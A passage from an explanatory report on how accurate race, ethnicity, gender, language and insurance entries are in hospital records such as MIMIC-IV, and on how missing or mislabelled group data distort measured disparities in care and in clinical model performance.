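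The University of Michigan's press article on this study contains a serious error. It reports that nearly 26% of the adults first registered as Black had a different race at their second visit. The study included 89,212 such adults, and 26% of them would be about 23,000 people, more than three times the number of adults whose entry changed at all. In the paper itself, the figure is about children, and it is a share of the changes. Of all the children whose entry changed, 25.8% had "Black" on file at their first visit. Multiplying each published share by the number of changes gives the rate at which each group's entries actually changed:

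| Entry at first visit | Share of all changes in that age group | Patients with this entry | Share of them whose entry changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, adults | 32.3% | 276,664 | 0.8% |
| Multiracial, adults | 17.7% | 3,260 | 38% |
| Other, adults | 22.7% | 10,223 | 15% |
| Black, children | 25.8% | 43,399 | 5% |
| Other, children | 38.7% | 14,961 | 22% |

Salhi and colleagues do not give the share for Black adults, but it was smaller than the 17.7% for multiracial adults. So fewer than 1.4% of Black adults had a changed entry, compared with 26% in the press article.

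These rates measure consistency, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. If staff guess a patient's race once and never ask again, the record will be perfectly consistent even if the guess was wrong. In the Florida emergency department, for example, staff collect race only if the system has no entry from an earlier visit. A changed entry can also be a correction, or reflect a patient's decision to answer differently.

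Ethnicity records from general practices in England show a similar ranking of groups. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording* covers 19.6 million patients with a recorded ethnicity, of whom 3.1% had an entry that conflicted with their latest one. The share with a conflicting entry was 1.1% for white patients, 6.4% for Asian patients, 14.6% for Black patients and 32.2% for patients of mixed ethnicity.

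### Linking records to the Census

*Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) linked the records of 5.86 million US primary care patients to their answers in the last three censuses and in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey. Their practices had recorded no race or ethnicity for 19.3% of them. Of the 4.72 million patients with an entry, 8.0% had a conflicting one in the Census data. Many of these were multiracial patients whose practice had recorded only one of their races. Counting them as matches lowers the conflict rate to 5.4%.

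The linkage also shows the race of patients whose entries were blank. Practices had no entry for 18% of white patients, 35% of Asian patients and 39% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Where there was an entry, it conflicted with the Census for under 2% of white patients, 14% of Asian patients, 43% of Pacific Islanders and more than 99% of multiracial patients. These errors overstated the share of patients who were white, since two-thirds of the people with conflicting entries were white in the medical record and only 15% were white in the Census data.

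Replacing the practices' entries with Census answers changed some conclusions about disparities. When patients were grouped by the practices' entries, 13.7% of Pacific Islander patients and 12.4% of white patients had a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When they were grouped by their Census answers, the rates were 17.0% and 11.5%, a gap too large to be due to chance.

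Using Census answers widened the gap in diabetes rates between Pacific Islander and white patients, because the Pacific Islander rate rose and the white rate fell. The published counts imply that fewer than one in five of the patients whom practices listed as Pacific Islander had given the Census that answer, although some of the others may have named it among several races. These wrongly or partly labelled patients had diabetes less often, which lowered the group's rate in the practices' records. More than 20% of the patients whom both sources identified as Pacific Islander had the diagnosis. Only 7.1% of the white patients with blank entries had it, so adding them to the white group lowered that group's rate.

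Better labels raised some rates for minority groups and lowered others. Pacific Islanders' rate of rhinitis (inflammation of the nose) fell by 4.8 points, and Hispanic patients' rates of high blood pressure, cough and lipid disorders each fell by nearly 4 points. Estimates changed for all 50 conditions and healthcare events that Ouyang and colleagues examined, and they changed most for the smallest groups. MIMIC-IV has only 257 Pacific Islander inpatients, so a few dozen wrong entries could change any result for that group.

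The Census is an imperfect standard too, since one person answers for the whole household. When Ouyang and colleagues compared 270,230 people's answers in the 2020 Census with their answers in a recent American Community Survey, 5.1% conflicted. People also change how they see themselves. Hudson and colleagues describe panel surveys that asked the same adults their race several years apart. About 4% of white and Black respondents changed their answer, as did 12% of Asian, 20% of Hispanic and 52% of mixed-race respondents. No hospital could therefore reach 100% agreement, however carefully it asked, and some patients may have no single correct entry.

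### Why entries go wrong

Registration clerks sometimes judge race by appearance. Jorgensen, Thorlby and colleagues (2010), in *Responses of Massachusetts hospitals to a state mandate*, interviewed executives from 28 hospitals about a state rule that, from 2007, required hospitals to ask patients their race, ethnicity and preferred language. Before the rule, 26 of the 28 had relied wholly or partly on what staff observed.

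Staff may not ask patients even when required to, because the question can be awkward. Executives from 17 of the hospitals mentioned staff who worried about making patients uncomfortable, and one executive suspected staff of altering the procedure to avoid this. Cowden and colleagues report that registration staff in Kansas City also sometimes assumed the answer. *The Journey Toward Health Care Equity*, a national survey of hospitals, found that 95% required staff to ask, but 59% did not audit how many entries were missing or unknown.

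Guessing a patient's race or ethnicity is especially risky with children. In Florida, the record was wrong for 79% of children whose race or ethnicity differed from their parent's and for 18% of the rest. Staff may have guessed from the parent's appearance, but many of the children who differed from their parent were probably multiracial, which made an error likely anyway.

Badly designed forms also cause errors. In Kansas City, the "Ethnicity" field was only for recording whether the patient was Hispanic, while an optional field called "Nationality" was meant for ethnic background. Some Massachusetts hospitals found that patients didn't understand the word "ethnicity", and that Hispanic patients were upset that there was no Hispanic option under race.

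Ouyang and colleagues found strong signs of the same problem in primary care. Ten of the 1,290 practices they studied accounted for 28% of the patients listed as non-Hispanic by their practice but as Hispanic in the Census data. Of the multiracial patients listed under a single race, 86% came from large practices that had recorded no multiracial patients at all. That pattern is much more likely to come from software that accepts only one race than from individual clerks' mistakes. Better software is not enough on its own, though, since staff at the Florida hospital could select several races and rarely did.

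The effect of longer menus is less clear. Freed and colleagues argue that more categories lead to more errors, which is plausible for exact matches. But after they merged the categories, the system with six options had the lowest match rate of the three, so a long menu need not harm a study that uses broad groups. Their survey also could not detect the main fault of a short menu, missing categories, because each form copied the hospital's own options. Parents at system B, for example, could not tick "Middle Eastern" on the survey either. Differences between hospitals' menus also cause problems when researchers pool records. *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity* reports that 21% of records in a national COVID-19 database did not fit the standard categories, including 12% that had no race or ethnicity.

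Some patients refuse to answer. In Massachusetts, a few thought that stating their ethnicity would get them worse care, and others would say only that they were American. But a recorded refusal isn't always final. Five children in the Florida study had "declines to state" in their records, yet the parents of all five answered when researchers asked, and no parent in the study chose "I don't want to say". The 998 inpatients with "declined to answer" in MIMIC-IV may likewise include people who would have answered if someone else had asked or if the question had been explained better.

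Illness is the least studied cause of these errors. When a patient can't answer, staff must leave the field blank, ask a relative or guess. Surveys tend to miss these patients. Gutman and colleagues left out critically ill children, and *Differences in COVID-19 Hospitalizations by Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* describes a Honolulu hospital's survey that excluded everyone in intensive care or unable to speak. Many researchers use MIMIC-IV to study intensive care, where error rates could therefore be higher than any of the figures above.

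### Gender

Few studies have checked gender. Proumen, Connolly and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, surveyed 117 inpatients at an academic medical centre in Syracuse, New York. The hospital's records had the wrong race for 13% of them, including every multiracial patient, and the wrong ethnicity for 6%. Gender identity was missing for 100 patients and wrong for two of the other 17. Six patients described themselves as transgender or gender-neutral, but the records showed only one transgender patient and no gender-neutral ones. Proumen and colleagues also cite a study at a larger hospital, Rush University Medical Center, in which 76% of 49,314 inpatients had no gender identity on file.

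These results concern a field that MIMIC-IV lacks. The Syracuse survey gives only limited evidence about the ordinary male or female entry. Seven patients stated a gender identity that differed from their recorded legal sex. Six of them were the transgender and gender-neutral patients, which leaves one apparent mismatch among the other 111. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* made a much larger comparison, matching the records of diabetes patients at a Florida health system to their Medicare claims. Sex agreed for 100% of patients in every year from 2013 to 2020, and race and ethnicity for about 93%. Medicare's entry for sex is not self-reported, and both sources may come from the same identity documents. Still, the male or female entry is probably right for nearly all patients if it means legal sex.

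### Language and insurance

Hospital records miss many patients who prefer a language other than English. Ford, Bodley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of preferred language data in a multi-hospital electronic health record*, asked 323 inpatients at three Toronto hospitals which language they preferred for discussing their care. Of the 124 who preferred a language other than English, the record correctly showed this for 69%. It wrongly listed another language for only seven of the 199 who preferred English. Of the patients with "English" on file, 17% preferred another language. Accuracy varies widely between hospitals. Ford and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which one Toronto hospital's records identified 81% of the patients who preferred a language other than English, while another's identified 12%.

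In the Massachusetts clinics, a fifth of the people who took the survey in Spanish had English recorded as their language, and over a third of those with Spanish recorded took it in English. Proumen and colleagues report that the recorded language matched survey responses for all 117 of their patients, but the survey was in English and all the patients preferred English, so the study could not test the accuracy of the language field.

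No published study appears to have checked a hospital's insurance field against patients' actual coverage. Indirect evidence suggests that the field should be more accurate than the race field, because a wrong entry costs the hospital money and someone is likely to notice. Massachusetts insurers also share a database that gives a patient's current insurance with nearly 100% accuracy, according to *Experiences applying for and understanding health insurance under Massachusetts health care reform*, a study that used it in three emergency departments. But insurance recorded correctly at registration can still end up in the wrong category later, as probably happened to some Medicaid patients in older versions of MIMIC-IV.

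### Beth Israel's own entries

The Massachusetts rule is the best reason to think that Beth Israel's staff asked most patients for their race. It covered every acute-care hospital in the state, and hospitals had to start reporting the answers in April 2007, the year before MIMIC-IV's first patients arrived. The state also required an expanded list of 33 ethnic groups, which may be why MIMIC-IV has codes as specific as "Cape Verdean". Race records are less certain for patients who first registered before 2007, because a clerk's old guess could have carried over into the database if no one asked them again.

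MIMIC-IV's patients are also adults, and hospitals seem to record race more accurately for adults than for children. In *Race and Ethnicity in Oracle EHR Real-World Data*, a conference abstract on about 30,000 people in one software company's records, recorded race matched self-report for 46% of children under 15 and 86% of people aged 75 and over. The Michigan and Kansas City error rates therefore probably overstate the errors for Boston's older patients, at least for those who were awake to state their race.

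*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) adds race and sex to a set of heart scans from MIMIC-IV patients and, when a patient's race entries conflict, uses the most frequent one. Anyone with access to the database could count these conflicts by group, as Salhi and colleagues did in Michigan, to measure how consistent the entries are. To measure accuracy, the hospital would have to ask its patients. Ford and colleagues showed that this is possible even in intensive care, where they contacted a relative or other decision-maker if the patient couldn't answer.

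## How missing and wrong group labels distort a measured gap

Nobody has published an error rate for Beth Israel's race entries, but one can calculate how a given error rate would change the measured gap between groups. If staff make mistakes at random, the measured gap is too small. If their mistakes depend on how ill the patients are, it can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. Blank entries distort the gap in similar ways, and the usual methods of handling them can give very different estimates.

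### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose a researcher wants to compare a model's sensitivity for Black patients with its sensitivity for everyone else. Sensitivity covers only patients who have the outcome, so ignore all the others. Write $r_B$ for the model's true sensitivity among Black patients and $r_O$ for its true sensitivity among other patients. The researcher can't observe either directly, because the file shows only recorded race. Two numbers describe how good the race entries are:

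- PPV is the share of patients recorded as Black who are Black.
- NPV is the share of patients recorded as not Black who are not Black.

(PPV described a model's alarms earlier. Here it describes the race entries.)

The patients recorded as Black are a mixture of Black patients and patients who are there by mistake. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the model's errors, the misplaced patients are typical of their true group, and the sensitivities that the researcher measures are

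$$\text{recorded as Black: } \text{PPV}\cdot r_B + (1-\text{PPV})\cdot r_O$$

$$\text{recorded as not Black: } (1-\text{NPV})\cdot r_B + \text{NPV}\cdot r_O$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\text{observed gap} = (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)\cdot(r_B - r_O)$$

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove an equivalent result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, as part of a method for training fair models on unreliable group labels. The result also holds for other rates, such as the false positive rate, as long as PPV and NPV are calculated for the patients the rate covers.

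A hypothetical group of 10,000 patients with the outcome, 13% of them Black, illustrates the size of the effect. In this example, the records correctly identify 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of the others, the figures Hudson and colleagues report from the Massachusetts clinics.

| | Recorded as Black | Recorded as not Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 922 | 378 | 1,300 |
| Not Black | 104 | 8,596 | 8,700 |
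| Total | 1,026 | 8,974 | 10,000 |

PPV is about 90% and NPV about 96%, so the measured gap is 0.86 times the true gap. A true gap of 10 points would appear as about 8.6 points, a modest loss given that almost three in ten Black patients are not recorded as Black.

The measured gap shrinks much more for smaller groups. If the group made up 1% of patients and the error rates stayed the same, PPV would fall to 37%, meaning most patients recorded as members would not belong to the group. A 10-point gap would then be measured as 3.7 points. Even if the records rarely mislabel majority patients, the majority is so large that those errors can outnumber the correctly labeled members of a small group.

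The formula works for any attribute with two values. In the Toronto hospitals where Ford and colleagues checked language entries, PPV was 95% for a language other than English and NPV was 83%, so the multiplier is 0.78. Most of the reduction in the measured gap comes from patients wrongly listed as preferring English.

A researcher who knew PPV and NPV could correct the observed gap by dividing it by the multiplier. Lamy and colleagues use the same idea in reverse, keeping a model's true gap below some limit by holding its observed gap below that limit times the multiplier. But dividing by the multiplier also enlarges the margin of error. Using another hospital's PPV and NPV is risky too, because both depend on the mix of patients and on how staff fill in the form.

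If errors are random and PPV and NPV add up to more than one, a true gap of zero stays at zero and a real gap keeps its direction. The real gap is then at least as large as the measured one, but this depends on the errors being random. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023), which applies the formula to guessed group labels, also assumes random errors, an assumption that is often hard to believe in a hospital.

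### Errors that depend on illness can do anything

Staff may guess the race of a patient who arrives unconscious. Such a patient is obviously very ill, so a model is likely to correctly predict that the patient will die. Wrong labels and correct predictions therefore tend to occur in the same patients.

The opposite can also happen. A patient who is new to the hospital has a short record, so the model has less data and staff have had fewer chances to correct a wrong entry. Wrong group labels will then tend to be more common among patients whose deaths the model misses.

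This invented example has 200 Black and 800 white patients who died. In each row, staff record some of the Black patients as white and make no other mistakes.

| Black patients recorded as white | True sensitivity, Black | True sensitivity, white | Measured, Black | Measured, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at random | 70% | 80% | 70% | 79% |
| 60, all flagged by the model | 80% | 80% | 71% | 81% |
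| 30, all missed by the model | 70% | 80% | 82% | 77% |

With random errors, the 10-point gap shrinks slightly, as the formula predicts. When the mislabelled patients are all patients the model flagged, an audit finds a 10-point gap in a model that has none. When they are all patients the model missed, a model that is worse for Black patients appears to be better for them. Only 3% of all the patients in that last row have a wrong label, so even a low overall error rate can reverse the measured gap.

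Real errors are unlikely to be this extreme, but they aren't random either. In the records that Ouyang and colleagues linked to the Census, only 22% of patients with a conflicting race entry were 65 or older, compared with 36% of those whose entries agreed. Patients with conflicting entries were also more likely to live in the most socially vulnerable areas (24% against 15%). Age and poverty affect both illness and treatment, so errors related to them can easily distort a comparison. Adjusting for age would help with the errors related to age, but not with those that depend on something the hospital didn't record.

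### Patients of unknown race

Missing labels would do little harm if the patients without them were typical. Statisticians call data *missing not at random* when the chance that an entry is blank depends on the unrecorded value itself, even among patients who are alike in everything the file does record. Data are *missing at random* if that chance depends only on recorded facts, such as whether the patient died, but dropping patients with blank entries can still distort a group's death rate. Race entries can be blank for either reason. In the Census linkage, practices left the field blank twice as often for Asian patients as for white patients.

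The dependence on outcome is clearest in the older MIMIC-III. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, studied 21,139 of its patients who had spent at least 48 hours in intensive care, along with 212,140 inpatients at Stanford. The table shows how many patients died in hospital, leaving out Stanford's American Indian, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander patients:

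| Recorded race | MIMIC-III patients | Died | Stanford patients | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14,995 | 12.9% | 111,452 | 2.0% |
| Black | 2,015 | 9.2% | 8,189 | 2.0% |
| Hispanic | 679 | 8.1% | 37,299 | 1.9% |
| Asian | 492 | 13.8% | 30,551 | 2.2% |
| Other | 573 | 14.0% | 14,789 | 2.3% |
| Declined to answer | 199 | 12.6% | 1,587 | 0.9% |
| Unknown | 2,186 | 20.3% | 5,348 | 5.7% |

In MIMIC-III, patients of unknown race died more than twice as often as Black patients and about one and a half times as often as white patients. They made up a tenth of the patients but about a sixth of the deaths. Everyone in this group had been in intensive care for at least two days, so deaths before anyone could ask about race can't fully explain the missing labels. Many may have been sedated or on a ventilator for the whole stay, with no relative present to answer for them.

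Patients who declined to give their race differ from those whose race is unknown. At Stanford, patients who declined died less than half as often as white patients, while patients of unknown race died almost three times as often. This difference makes sense because patients must be awake to decline. Researchers using MIMIC-IV should compare outcomes for patients recorded as "unknown", "unable to obtain" and "declined to answer" before combining these groups.

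Patients of unknown race are not always the sickest. In *Association of race/ethnicity with mortality in patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, 23.5% of the 425 patients of unknown race died, slightly below the 25.1% for all patients. In English emergency departments, patients of unknown ethnicity seem to be less sick than others. *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* found that 15% of records lacked a known ethnicity, and that this was more common for patients who were younger, needed only low-level care or left quickly. Patients with minor injuries may leave before anyone records their ethnicity.

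The source of the label also affects which patients lack one. English cancer researchers take a man's ethnicity from his hospital admissions, and many men with prostate cancer are not admitted until late in the disease. *Lifetime risk of being diagnosed with, or dying from, prostate cancer* reports that ethnicity was unknown for 25.8% of new cases in 2008–2010 but for only 4.6% of deaths. Over those years there were 24 deaths for every 100 diagnoses. Excluding men of unknown ethnicity raises that figure to 31, which makes the disease look deadlier than it was.

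### Dropping, merging, imputing and bounding

The simplest option is to **drop** patients with no recorded race. This gives the right rate for a group if its unlabelled members resemble its labelled ones, which is sometimes roughly true. *Enhancing Race and Ethnicity Information in Medicaid Data* (Census Bureau, 2023) used census answers to cut the share of people with no race or ethnicity in 2016 Medicaid enrolment records from 19% to 7%. In most states, filling in the blanks barely changed the death rates of Hispanic, white and Black enrollees. Massachusetts was one of the exceptions, with large changes for Hispanic and white enrollees. The report therefore treats dropping people as safe in most states but urges caution in the rest. A researcher with only the Medicaid file could not tell which states need that caution.

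Dropping patients also makes estimates less precise. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of software that handles insurers' advance approval of treatment, reran its analysis without people whose details were unknown. The margins of error for race widened, but the main conclusions stayed the same.

Merging patients of unknown race into "other" keeps everyone in the study, but the resulting group has little meaning. Pfohl and colleagues did this in MIMIC-III, where they also put Asian and Hispanic patients in the same category. The merged group had a death rate of 16.3%, compared with 12.9% for white patients. More than half of the group were patients of unknown race, and without them its death rate would have been about 11.7%, lower than that of white patients. A reader could easily take the published figure as evidence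 about minority patients, when it mostly reflects which patients were too ill to state their race.

To **impute** race is to predict it from other data in the file, such as language, insurance and age. A common version, multiple imputation, fills in the blanks several times with different plausible values, so that the final margin of error reflects some of the uncertainty. The predictions are based on patients whose race is known, so they can be wrong if race is related to those other attributes differently among patients whose race is missing. No single imputation method works best for every pattern of missing data, according to research by Jeanselme and colleagues on the fairness of models.

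A researcher can also **bound** the answer by asking how high or low it could be, whatever the missing labels are. Suppose a model detected 32 of 40 known deaths among Black patients, a sensitivity of 80%. Another 10 patients of unknown race died, and the model detected eight of them. Sensitivity for Black patients is lowest if the two missed patients were Black and the eight detected ones were not:

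$$\frac{32}{40+2} = \frac{32}{42} = 76\%$$

It is highest if the eight detected patients were Black and the two missed ones were not:

$$\frac{32+8}{40+8} = \frac{40}{48} = 83\%$$

The true figure for Black patients must lie between 76% and 83%. Bounds on the gap must also reflect that each unlabelled patient can be assigned to only one group. Suppose the model detected 272 of 320 known deaths among white patients, or 85%, and everyone is either Black or white. The gap is widest, at 76% against 85%, if the unlabelled patients whose deaths the model missed were Black and those whose deaths it detected were white. It is narrowest if the reverse is true, at 83% against 84%. The measured gap is 5 points, but the true gap could be anywhere from 1 to 9, with the model doing worse for Black patients in every case. These bounds cover only the missing labels, and having so few patients adds further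 uncertainty.

Bounds that allow for every possible value of the missing labels can be too wide to use. MIMIC-III has more patients of unknown race than Black patients. Depending on which patients of unknown race were Black, the death rate for Black patients could be anywhere from about 5% to 26%. Both extremes are implausible, since the upper one requires everyone of unknown race who died to be Black, and the lower one requires the same of everyone of unknown race who survived. A more useful estimate assumes that a tenth of the patients of unknown race were Black, about the same share as among patients with a recorded race, and that they died as often as the rest of that group. The rate for Black patients would then be 10.3% instead of 9.2%.

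Some researchers instead put all patients whose group is unknown in one group and then in the other. Singh, Freundlich and colleagues (2026), in *The Association Between Hispanic Ethnicity, Cholecystectomy, and Postoperative Mortality*, did this in a gallbladder surgery study where 18.5% of patients had no recorded ethnicity. The table gives the odds of dying within 30 days for Hispanic relative to non-Hispanic patients, adjusted for age, illness and other factors. A value below one means lower odds for Hispanic patients.

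| Patients of unknown ethnicity | Planned surgery | Unplanned surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| All counted as non-Hispanic | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| All counted as Hispanic | 1.12 | 0.53 |

For planned surgery, Hispanic patients had 65% lower odds of death when patients of unknown ethnicity were dropped, but this apparent advantage disappears if those patients were Hispanic. The paper's abstract gives only the first result. The finding that Hispanic patients more often had emergency surgery held up under both assignments of the unknown patients. Splitting the unknown patients by whether they died would give the most extreme results, so this test doesn't show the true worst case.

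Results can also be unstable when no labels are missing. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran audits on US census survey data to choose between several methods of making a model fairer. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommended method in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels, a different random seed and partly different people changed it in 54%. Tomar measured the gaps with the complete labels throughout, so the experiment didn't test the distortions described above. Still, a researcher who reports that a result changed after dropping patients with unknown labels should also report how much it changes between runs when no labels are missing.

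### Labels that arrive late

Some missing race labels are filled in later. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.3 million adults in US primary care whose race was eventually recorded. For 73% of them it arrived late, and for more than half it was at least 60 days late. The dates show when the information reached a national registry, which may be some time after the patient gave it.

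Patients whose race was recorded late were older and sicker, made more visits, and were more often white. To measure the effect of these delays, Gosciak and colleagues took 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018 and calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group. They first used only the 59% of patients whose race was known when the quarter ended, then repeated the calculation as the missing entries came in. The health data stayed fixed, so any change came from the race labels.

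The early estimates were usually too low. For example, they understated the share of Hispanic patients who had a standard blood test for diabetes by 5.6 percentage points. Gaps between groups were less affected, because most of the errors were in the same direction and partly cancelled out. For that blood test, the average error was 4.8 points in a group's rate but 1.3 points in the gap between two groups.

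This cancelling was less reliable in smaller areas. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. Within single practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. A clinic that checks its own figures every quarter could miss a real disparity or act on one that doesn't exist.

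MIMIC-IV's records were extracted well after most of the visits, so they should include most late entries. But a late entry is made only if the patient survives and has further contact with the hospital. Some entries that would only be delayed in primary care are therefore presumably never made in intensive care, which may be another reason why patients of unknown race have such a high death rate.

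### Inferring race from names and addresses

Lenders and health plans often don't know their customers' race, so analysts estimate it. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname with the area where they live, using census data on both. For each racial group $g$, surname $s$ and area $a$, it calculates

$$P(g \mid s, a) \propto P(g \mid s)\cdot P(a \mid g)$$

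Here $P(g \mid s)$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and $P(a \mid g)$ is the share of the group who live in that area. The analyst multiplies the two for every group, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For example, suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and Black Americans are five times as likely as white Americans to live in the patient's neighbourhood. The estimated chance that the patient is Black is five in six, or 83%. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group.

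An analyst then has to estimate the gap from these probabilities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) derives the bias of two methods for doing this. The first assigns each person to a group if the probability passes a threshold. The second counts each person in every group, weighted by probability, so someone with an 83% chance of being Black has a weight of 0.83 in the Black group.

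Using thresholds to assign people to groups can greatly exaggerate a gap. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns groups by neighbourhood counts everyone in the rich one as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, so the gap appears to be 100 points. In a second version, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, and the threshold method still turns a true gap of 10 points into 46.

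Fractional counting gives the right answer in the first example because the lender treats neighbours alike. It is less accurate when a lender treats neighbours differently because of their race, and it understates the gap if the advantaged group does better within most areas. This is a serious drawback in a study of medical care, where the researcher is looking for unequal treatment of otherwise similar patients. In about 17 million real mortgage applications for which the applicants' race was known, thresholds overstated the gaps between groups and fractional counting understated them.

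To compensate for late race entries, Gosciak and colleagues tried a version of BISG that also uses first names. It distinguished Hispanic patients from others very well (AUROC 0.94), but American Indian and Alaska Native patients much less well (0.68). It made estimates of the groups' rates more accurate for all six health measures, but significantly improved estimates of the gaps between groups for only three. Predicting individuals' race well therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate of a disparity.

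A more cautious approach is to calculate the full range of gaps consistent with the data, as *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) does for differences in sensitivity. For example, if 70% of the patients in an area are white and a model flags 60% of all patients there, then between 30% and 60% of the area's patients are both white and flagged. If 99% are white, the range narrows to between 59% and 60%. Such bounds are informative where names and addresses nearly determine race, but very wide where they don't.

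Outside users of MIMIC-IV cannot use BISG, because de-identification removed the names and addresses it needs. The public mortgage file that Chen and colleagues used also lacked surnames, but unlike MIMIC-IV it gave each applicant's census tract, a small neighbourhood unit. Nor can outside users link patients to their census answers, because the Census Bureau system that Ouyang and colleagues relied on matched people by details such as name, address and Social Security number before removing them. Only someone with access to Beth Israel's original files could use either method. Outside researchers can impute race only from the attributes that remain, such as language, which is little help for the nine in ten inpatients whose primary language is English.

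## Comparisons of tests and treatment between patient groups

Two 2025 studies used MIMIC-IV to compare the care given to different groups of patients. They covered decisions in the emergency department and a blood test in intensive care. Both found some differences, but it is much harder to tell whether these came from bias or from patients' different needs.

### Triage, admission and length of stay

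When a patient arrives at the emergency department, a triage nurse scores their urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and a doctor later decides whether to admit them. Coggan and colleagues compared triage scores, admissions and lengths of stay across 389,835 visits by 190,578 adults between 2011 and 2019. They excluded 8.3% of visits for missing or impossible data, such as unrecorded vital signs at triage, but kept patients of unknown race as a separate group.

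The researchers matched similar visits to make the comparison fairer. For Black and white patients, they used a statistical model to estimate how likely each visit was to be a Black patient's, based on other information in the record. They then paired Black and white patients' visits that had nearly equal estimates. For triage, the model used the patient's complaint, pain, vital signs, recent hospital visits, and when and how the patient arrived. For admission and length of stay, it also used the triage score, later vital signs and the severity of the diagnoses.

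The table gives odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. The comparison group is white patients, except in the last row, where it is women. A long stay is one longer than the median, which was 390 minutes for admitted patients and 300 for those sent home.

| Group | Urgent triage score | Admission | Long stay before admission | Long stay before going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.76 (0.75–0.78) | 0.74 (0.73–0.76) | 1.14 (1.10–1.18) | 0.99 (0.97–1.02) |
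| Hispanic | 0.79 (0.76–0.82) | 0.68 (0.65–0.70) | 1.06 (0.98–1.14) | 1.02 (0.98–1.06) |
| Asian | 0.89 (0.85–0.93) | 0.87 (0.83–0.92) | 1.03 (0.94–1.12) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |
| Unknown race | 1.11 (1.01–1.22) | 1.04 (0.95–1.15) | 0.76 (0.61–0.95) | 1.03 (0.85–1.24) |
| Men | 1.16 (1.14–1.18) | 1.16 (1.14–1.18) | 0.91 (0.88–0.93) | 0.90 (0.88–0.91) |

Before matching, 27% of Black patients' visits and 42% of white patients' visits led to admission, an odds ratio of 0.52. Matching therefore removed about half of the gap.

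Age may account for much of the rest. Coggan and colleagues do not list it among their adjustment variables, although patients in their eighties had more than four times the odds of admission of patients under 30. Black patients in this emergency department are also younger, with a median age of 46 against 55 for white patients, according to *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024). That study matched Black and white patients at the same hospital exactly on age, sex, complaint and triage score. In the matched visits, staff admitted 37.7% of white patients and 35.0% of Black patients, an odds ratio of about 0.89 for Black patients.

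The two estimates are not fully comparable because Chang and colleagues counted observation stays as admissions, left out psychiatric cases and found matches for only 51% of Black patients' visits. Still, a ratio of 0.74 probably overstates the gap between Black and white patients of the same age.

Black patients' longer stays before admission are also hard to interpret, even after adjustment for insurance and language. Coggan and colleagues could not separate the time a doctor took to decide on admission from the time the patient then waited for a bed, and they had no direct measure of how crowded the department was.

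### Lactate tests in sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and doctors measure blood lactate to help judge its severity. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Pradhan, Haug and colleagues, 2025) examined whether ICU staff ordered this test equally often for different groups.

The study started with 73,140 ICU stays from 2008 to 2019. It excluded patients without sepsis, stays under a day, repeat ICU stays and patients whose recorded race was unknown or not white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. This left 19,635 patients, 15,601 of whom had a lactate test on their first day. The abstract gives only the figure of 15,601, but the comparison of who got a first-day test must also have included patients who didn't get one.

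The adjustments covered demographics, other illnesses, the source of infection, whether the admission was planned, fluids given, and the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. The table compares each group with white patients, men, or patients proficient in English. Some of the first-day figures come from the preprint by Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), which has the same main title.

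| Group | Test on day 1 (odds ratio) | Tests per day in the ICU (rate ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.19 (1.06–1.34) | 1.01 (0.94–1.09) |
| Hispanic | 0.98 (0.89–1.08) | 1.12 (0.99–1.26) |
| Asian | 1.08 (0.93–1.24) | 1.08 (0.95–1.23) |
| Women | 1.02 (0.96–1.09) | 0.94 (0.90–0.98) |
| Limited English | 0.96 (0.86–1.07) | 0.94 (0.86–1.03) |

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. However, Black patients were somewhat more likely to get a test on the first day, and women got about 6% fewer tests per day. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that differences of this size may not matter medically.

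The paper is less clear about how it handled race and insurance. It reports that 14.6% of the final cohort were "others", but also that this group was excluded. If some of these patients stayed in the analysis, it isn't clear which group they were in. If all of them were excluded, the study lost many patients of unknown race, a group with unusually high mortality in MIMIC-III.

Pradhan and colleagues also report 7% more tests for privately insured patients, though they mistakenly describe this as fewer tests in their discussion. The preprint's patient table uses MIMIC-IV's older insurance categories, so the "private" group is probably the "Other" category, which includes uninsured patients.

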